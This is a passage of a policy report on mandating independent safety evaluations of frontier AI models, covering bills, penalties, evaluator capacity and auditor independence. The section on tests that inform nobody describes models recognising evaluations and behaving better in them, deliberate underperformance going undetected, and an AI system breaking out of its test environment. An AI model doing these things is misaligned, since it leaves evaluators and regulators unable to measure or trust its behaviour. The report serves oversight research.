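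| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Continuing checks | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Before release | Yes, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the company | Before internal use or release | Yes |

The bills' treatment of state laws has changed quickly. A June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have suspended state rules on model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to a document from Trahan's office. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding the states a "non-starter". None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

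None of the bills has become law. Democrats will control Congress from January, which improves the chances of a vote, but President Trump opposes regulation, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of it would take effect 18 months later, and a developer that releases a model every ten weeks would release seven more in that time.

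### Whether the penalties are large enough

A developer can refuse evaluation and treat the fine as a business cost. The hypothetical developer from the discussion of purchasing rules earned $20 billion a year at a 50 per cent profit margin, and evaluation cost it $400 million a year, mostly through delay. The table shows what it would pay if it refused for a whole year and the authorities always caught it.

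| Penalty | Yearly cost of refusing | More than $400 million? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million per violation, as in California, for five releases | $5 million | No |
| $100,000 a day, the minimum in Warner's July bill | $36.5 million | No |
| $1 million a day, the minimum in the Risk Evaluation Act | $365 million | No |
| 3 per cent of turnover, the EU maximum | $600 million | Yes |
| Loss of all sales for 30 days | $822 million | Yes |

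Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives the figure of $1 million a day. *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, gives the same figure as that act's maximum for each violation. If testing early checkpoints cut the cost of evaluation to $100 million, either fine would be enough to get a reluctant developer to submit.

Even the EU's maximum fine works only if the developer expects to pay it. If the fine is $600 million, submitting to evaluation is cheaper only when the chance of paying the fine exceeds two in three. Keeping a model off the market is a stronger threat, because 15 days without sales would cost this developer more than the evaluation. The regulator also doesn't have to choose a fine that suits both a start-up and Google. But officials could use this power arbitrarily, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's models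 in June showed, so the provisions for a court challenge matter.

### Which models a threshold catches

A legal mandate works only if its definition covers the dangerous models. The European and Californian laws rely mainly on training compute because a developer knows it in advance and a regulator can estimate it. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces of text, called tokens, in its training data. DeepSeek's V3, one of the strongest open-weight models when it came out in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

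A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training gets more efficient. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, so California's law would not cover a model as dangerous as one it covers now. Lowering the threshold would help, but it would also cover many harmless models as computing gets cheaper.

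Revenue thresholds protect small companies from paperwork, but they can miss a well-funded laboratory that hasn't started selling anything. A better rule would cover any model that exceeds the compute threshold or performs close to the frontier on a short screening test. This test could be cheap, since it would only need to identify which models require a proper evaluation. The Commission can already cover some models below the compute threshold by designating them, but somebody has to notice them first.

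### Foreign and open-weight developers

A legislature can reach a foreign company by making evaluation a condition of selling in its market. This works well if the company wants the customers. But a Chinese developer with $50 million a year in European revenue and a 50 per cent margin would lose only $25 million a year in profit by leaving, which may be less than the evaluation would cost.

Large developers can also withhold some products from a market. In 2024, Meta did not offer EU users the versions of Llama 3.2 that could interpret images, citing uncertainty about EU rules, and so avoided some obligations. Withholding a product is more expensive when the market is bigger, so evaluation rules would be more powerful if the EU and the United States required the same tests and accepted each other's.

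Open weights are harder to control because anyone can copy the file once it is online. A law could forbid cloud companies from hosting an untested frontier model commercially. This would deter most businesses, but not a criminal who rents a few processors. Evaluators can already test open-weight models without the developer's consent, so a mandate adds less for them than for closed models. A mandate could still help by requiring developers to let evaluators test the weights before publication, when developers can still decide not to release them.

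### Enough competent evaluators

A mandate can also fail for lack of people to do the tests. Even the first embedded assessments, at Anthropic and OpenAI, were short-staffed.

Suppose eight frontier developers together release 32 models a year, and the law requires three tests of each model, for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, or 96 tests in all. If each test takes a team 20 business days, a team working 220 days a year can do 11, so nine teams would be enough if they did nothing else. Teams also have to write new tests, because developers can train their models on old ones. If that takes half their time, the country needs 18 teams, or 108 people in teams of six. Placing another six people permanently inside each developer would bring the total to 156.

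That isn't many people for an industry this rich. At $500,000 each, including equipment, they would cost $78 million a year, or just under $10 million per developer. They would be hard to hire, because the same specialists can work for the developers, often for more money. A levy on developers could fund competitive salaries without letting a company choose who gets its money. The US nuclear regulator already recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it oversees.

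The EU code's exception for developers that can't find an evaluator makes this shortage more serious. A developer is most likely to qualify when all its competitors are looking for evaluators too, so the duty could weaken just as it covers more companies. Legislators could reduce the problem by starting with the most capable models and one danger, probably hacking, where evaluators have the most experience. European crash law similarly covered new designs first and gave carmakers five more years for the rest of their cars. AI regulators shouldn't take that long, but a year of smaller tests would be better than a mandate too large to carry out.

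### Cost, delay and competition with China

Delay is a more serious objection than the evaluators' salaries, which are minor for companies above a $500 million revenue threshold. Warner's 45 days would take up 64 per cent of a ten-week release cycle. Customers would get each model later, and a company might lose sales to a foreign competitor that had not waited. But the developer could train its next model during the test, so releases would still come ten weeks apart and the schedule would shift by 45 days only once.

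This also bears on competition with China, which Cruz described as an economic and ideological race. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, warned against smothering American innovation and that Trump went further in dismissing the urgency of regulation. A 45-day delay would be a real setback, particularly in hacking, where CAISI's estimates suggest it could cut the American lead over Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from about four months to two and a half. By the same estimates, the overall lead over DeepSeek's V4 Pro could fall from eight months to six and a half.

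The actual loss would probably be smaller. Chinese developers that learn from American models by collecting their answers can't start until those models are available, so delaying a release delays them too. The American government could still use a new model to defend its own networks during the test. A rule based on market access would also make Chinese companies that sell in the United States wait. And since 2023, China has itself required companies to complete a security assessment and register before they offer many chatbots to the public, though officials concentrate on political content.

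Supporters of a mandate also argue that voluntary restraint is least reliable when companies have the most to gain. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's September bill, asked the Senate whether companies heading for the largest IPOs in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, made a different argument. In a statement published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, she pointed to the AI system that had just broken out of its developer's test environment and said that staying ahead of America's adversaries required both innovation and guardrails. A model that attacks American companies during testing helps those adversaries, which is a good reason to accept a modest delay.

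## Evaluations that satisfy a rule without informing anyone

A law that requires companies to submit to testing may not produce much useful information. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to hire an outside auditor every year, and the authorities could close a factory that refused. But the regulator thought the audits so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

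AI evaluations could also satisfy a rule without informing anyone. A developer can train its model to do well on the test, hire a lenient evaluator, or control how long the evaluator works and what it publishes. Pressuring developers to take part doesn't prevent this, and a company that gives in reluctantly has more reason than most to try it.

### Cars built for one side of a crash

In 2012, IIHS introduced a frontal crash test in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier. IIHS tested the driver's side because a car always has a driver but not always a front passenger. By 2016, 13 car makers had responded by changing the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a "good" rating.

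IIHS engineers ran the same 40 mph test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with that rating (*Small overlap gap*, 2016).

| Model | Driver's side (rated) | Passenger's side (not rated at the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The barrier pushed up to 13 inches farther into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened. The Rogue's door-hinge pillar tore off. With their bumper covers removed, both cars had visibly different structures on the left and right. The Forester and CX-5 looked the same on both sides but also held up much worse on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker metal only on the side that IIHS tested.

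Some of the gap had innocent causes. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's side of any car. The Encore's structure did equally well on both sides, but the car lost marks because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. IIHS had also encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker.

The best evidence that ratings had influenced the designs comes from an older IIHS test, which hits 40 per cent of the car's width. When IIHS ran it on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and CR-V, both cars did about as well as on the driver's side. Other countries run that test too, including some where people drive on the left and the driver sits on the other side, so a maker selling worldwide had to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the narrower test, and a maker could earn its top rating by strengthening one side.

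IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and made an acceptable result a condition of its highest award for 2018. FenderBender (2018) reported that five of seven small SUVs earned a "good" rating in tests that April.

### AI models trained for the test

An AI developer can train its model on the questions in a well-known benchmark, or on similar ones. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, suggests in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies may be doing this if every model scores 95 per cent on a benchmark. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results are consistent with such training, since it nearly matched GPT-5.5 on public mathematics tests but fell far behind on CAISI's private software test. The model may also be better at mathematics than at programming, which would explain part of the gap.

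Private, frequently changed tests are the obvious remedy, and CAISI already uses one, but they are expensive. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, using serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 40 such flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million. It would also lose value each time an evaluator ran it on the servers of a developer that was free to record the questions. Signatories of the EU's code of practice are not allowed to record them.

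A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel engines to run more cleanly during emissions tests, but an AI model can come to behave differently without anyone deliberately programming it to. Training may reward good behaviour in situations that look like tests, and the model may learn to tell those situations from real work.

In 2025, Needham and co-authors tested how well models can tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

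A model may suspect that it is being tested even when nobody asks. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of one set of automated trials. The true rate could be higher, because a model can respond to signs of a test without writing about them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that models were cheating more and learning when evaluators were testing them. This is more worrying because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected.

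A simple formula shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of real tasks, recognises a share *r* of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. The evaluator then measures a rate of

(1 − *r*)*m*

If the model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks but behaves well in the 80 per cent of tests it recognises, the evaluator sees misbehaviour in only 1 per cent of tests. If the next version recognises 95 per cent of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.25 per cent, and the developer can report a fourfold improvement even though the model is no safer.

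Evaluators can make tests more realistic, or examine how the model behaves when company staff use it for real work. Examining real use is the closest equivalent to an unannounced inspection, and METR's employee-like access at Anthropic should make it possible there. An evaluator with access to a model's internals can also try to suppress the signals associated with recognising a test and see whether behaviour gets worse. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5 and saw somewhat more misbehaviour in some tests. Outside evaluators rarely get enough access to repeat the experiment on a closed model.

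### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on hiring a lenient evaluator comes from the Gujarat factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, which they report in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Under the existing system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An audit could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), which was less than the cost of taking the required measurements, and some auditors had evidently not taken them.

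The system required auditors to have technical qualifications and get a new certificate every two years, barred them from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off any who filed false reports. These safeguards had not worked, which matters because AI policy proposals often include similar rules.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

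1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly. Factories in the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat visits earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

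Near the end, the colleges also visited a sample of factories in the old system, whose auditors did not expect the visits. The colleges found that 29 per cent of the auditors' reports had falsely put pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to file a false reading of this kind, and the pollution they reported was 50 to 70 per cent higher. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and comparing each firm's reports under the two systems gave much the same result. The improvement therefore came from the same firms reporting more honestly when factories did not choose or pay them, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

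The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories with assigned auditors. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. More accurate audits would probably have reduced pollution less if nobody had acted on them.

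Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But they explain why repeat visits alone might not be enough. An auditor who expects to gain W in future business from a lenient report, and to lose D if a re-check exposes it, has a financial reason to be lenient when

W > bD

where b is the chance of exposure. Suppose an AI auditor expects leniency towards a developer to bring it $1 million in future work, while exposure would cost it $3 million and has a 20 per cent chance of happening. The expected loss is only $600,000, so leniency pays. If somebody else assigns the auditors, leniency no longer brings in business, W falls to about zero, and the same re-check is enough to keep the auditor honest.

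### AI companies that choose their own evaluators

Six companies must hire auditors by 31 December, and Illinois will require them from 2028. In both cases each company picks its own auditor, as in the old system in Gujarat. AI auditors are probably more careful than the Gujarat auditors who sold reports for $200, and many care about the risks. But financial auditors and credit-rating agencies also have reputations to protect, and this has not always kept them honest.

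OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they offer evaluators fees that don't depend on the findings. Such fees don't reward favorable findings directly, but the evaluator still has an interest in being hired again. An evaluator that takes no money has a similar interest in being given access again. Chan told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system similar to the Gujarat reform. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The proposal argues that claims about AI safety rely entirely on companies' own tests or on testers they select. This is slightly exaggerated, since CAISI, AISI and METR have tested Chinese models uninvited, but it is nearly true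 of American models. Tech Policy Press published a simpler plan, in which frontier companies would pay into a common fund and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide some of the first money. Pooling the money would make each evaluator less dependent on a single developer, but if the Forum also decided who received it, evaluators might be reluctant to annoy any of its members.

No AI evaluation scheme is publicly known to assign evaluators at random or pay them from a pooled fund. Random assignment would be harder than it was in Gujarat because few organisations are qualified, and a developer may have a sound security reason to reject one of them. The assigning body could let a developer turn down one evaluator, provided the reason is published.

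Re-checks would be cheaper to introduce. The earlier estimate was that a legal mandate would require 96 tests a year, with each team doing 11. Repeating a fifth of them would add 19 tests, which two more teams could do. The developer would have to keep the tested version of its model available. Otherwise, a second evaluator who got a different result could not tell whether the first test was careless or the model had been updated.

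### Conflicts of interest that a checklist can miss

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio have begun to use it. Under AEF-1, the developer may not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest.

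*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds several gaps in AEF-1. Its employment question covers only current employment by the developer or a direct competitor, whereas the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the correct answer to AEF-1's question was still "no". Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have been more open than the checklist required.

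AEF-1 also does not expressly bar a developer's competitor from controlling the assessor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in 2025. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and if Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. But a competitor could gain as much from a harsh report as the developer could from a lenient one. American heart-disease guidelines address this kind of conflict by letting experts with ties to a competing company join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

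These gaps are easy to fix, and a question about job talks would take one line. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's members also depend on a few donors, some with ties to AI companies. That is harder to fix because frontier evaluation is a small field in which almost everyone has worked with, or taken money from, somebody involved. A strict ban on past ties would leave hardly any evaluators, so disclosure and re-checks are more practical.

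### Short tests and vetoes on publication

Even an honest evaluator can learn little from a test that is too short. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. They often have to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it.

METR's June 2025 test of Chinese models took 1,048 runs per model. Over a shared connection that allowed 100 runs a day, that would take about 11 days, and an evaluator with only five days would complete 500 runs. If an evaluator sees no dangerous behaviour in *n* runs, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*, which is 0.6 per cent for 500 runs. At that rate, a model that does a million tasks a day could still misbehave 6,000 times daily. A report that "independent testers found no dangerous behaviour" would be accurate but not very reassuring.

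A developer can also influence what becomes public. Scale AI announced an agreement with what was then the US AI Safety Institute that let developers take tests with Scale and choose whether to share the results with the institute. This choice makes testing attractive to a nervous company, but the government would get a misleading picture of the industry if companies shared only their good results. OpenAI's embedded assessors have more freedom than this arrangement allows, despite the limits on what Apollo Research may publish from its conversations with employees.

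In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its terms, evaluators would have full editorial control and direct contact with the company's board. The company could request redactions only to protect interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security, and only through a time-limited process. The letter doesn't set the limit. If a developer replaced its model every ten weeks and the process ended 60 days after a model's release, the report would come out only ten days before the model was replaced.

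The table compares the Forum's conditions with those in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In the proposal, "auditing" covers both tests of models and checks on a company's conduct.

| Safeguard | AI Evaluator Forum | Brundage and colleagues | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the developer can't prepare for | Evaluators may choose any reasonable method | Auditors set their own measures and protect them from gaming | CAISI has a private test; the EU code restricts use of test data |
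| Choice of evaluator | Several evaluators, none owned or governed by a frontier company | Standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor | Companies choose |
| Payment | None that depends on findings; funding that survives a bad report | Urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company | METR takes no payment; some developers pay fees that don't depend on findings |
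| Moves between jobs | Disclose and reduce conflicts | Waiting periods in both directions | AEF-1 asks about current jobs |
| Publication | Findings and evidence, after time-limited redaction | A public summary or redacted report; the full report goes to the board | METR publishes its assessments of Anthropic; OpenAI's assessors face more limits |

Neither proposal guarantees evaluators continued access. The Forum wants their funding to continue after an unfavorable report, but a developer could still refuse to work with them again. A contract that guaranteed access to the next several models would help, because the developer could not respond to one unfavorable report by excluding the evaluator from the next test.

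### A public evaluator close to the White House

A government evaluator does not need developers' fees and may have enough influence to keep its access, but it can come under political pressure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, cites two anonymous former government officials who said that officials at CAISSI, the former CAISI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. A White House official said the plan was a response to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

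The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the acting director also runs NIST. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, though there is no public evidence that it has done so. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could be right, since a centre with more staff could run better tests while the public learned less about the results.

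Political direction could also make findings too harsh. The administration has been in a legal dispute with Anthropic and wants American companies to beat Chinese ones, so it might welcome bad news about some developers more than others. Outsiders can check the centre's results on Chinese open-weight models, as AISI did, but not its results on a closed American model tested in a classified setting.

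A law could require the centre to publish a summary of every test by a fixed date, withholding only details that would help attackers. The US government already publishes its crash-test results. Protecting the centre's leaders from dismissal would be harder. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which is one reason it prefers private auditors under federal supervision. But the clearinghouse it proposes would also be federal, so an administration might try to influence which auditor a company got. Assigning auditors by lottery would make such influence difficult.

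### Whether to accept a weak test first

Insisting on all these safeguards at once could leave reluctant developers untested for longer, when even a weak test can reveal an obvious danger. A company that might accept a friendly evaluator for two weeks could refuse an unfamiliar one with employee-level access and the right to publish.

Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous. A rigorous test would catch 80 per cent of them, a lenient one would catch 20 per cent, and neither raises false alarms. If developers submit all 100 models to the lenient test, it catches four. If strict conditions lead developers to submit only a representative half of the models, the rigorous test still catches eight. The lenient test catches more only if developers submit fewer than a quarter of the models on strict terms. In practice, developers might withhold the most dangerous models, which would somewhat reduce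 the rigorous test's advantage.

But the lenient test also passes 96 models, and 16 of them are dangerous. That is 17 per cent, hardly better than the 20 per cent before testing, and the developers of all 96 could now advertise that an outsider had found no problem. If a developer refuses the rigorous test, buyers and officials can at least see that its model is untested and keep pressing the developer.

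It makes sense to introduce the safeguards in stages, as IIHS did when it let car makers fix the driver's side first. Brundage and colleagues likewise define four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest, which matches current best practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI. The leading companies would aim to reach the second level soon, where auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

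Some safeguards should apply from the first test because they burden an honest developer very little. No payment should depend on the result, and the evaluator should be free to publish who chose and paid it, how long it had, what access it got and whether the developer removed anything from the report. Readers could then judge how much weight the test deserves. Employee-level access and assigned evaluators could come later, on a date the developer accepts when it first agrees to testing.

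Gujarat factories that lost the right to choose their auditors submitted audits at about the same rate as those that kept it. In the first year, 70 per cent of factories with assigned auditors filed a report, compared with 74 per cent of the others. In the second year the figures were 70 and 64 per cent, and neither difference was statistically significant. But the factories could be closed for refusing, and the central fund paid for the assigned auditors. An AI developer can leave a voluntary scheme, so evaluators will probably not be assigned until a law or a large buyer requires it.
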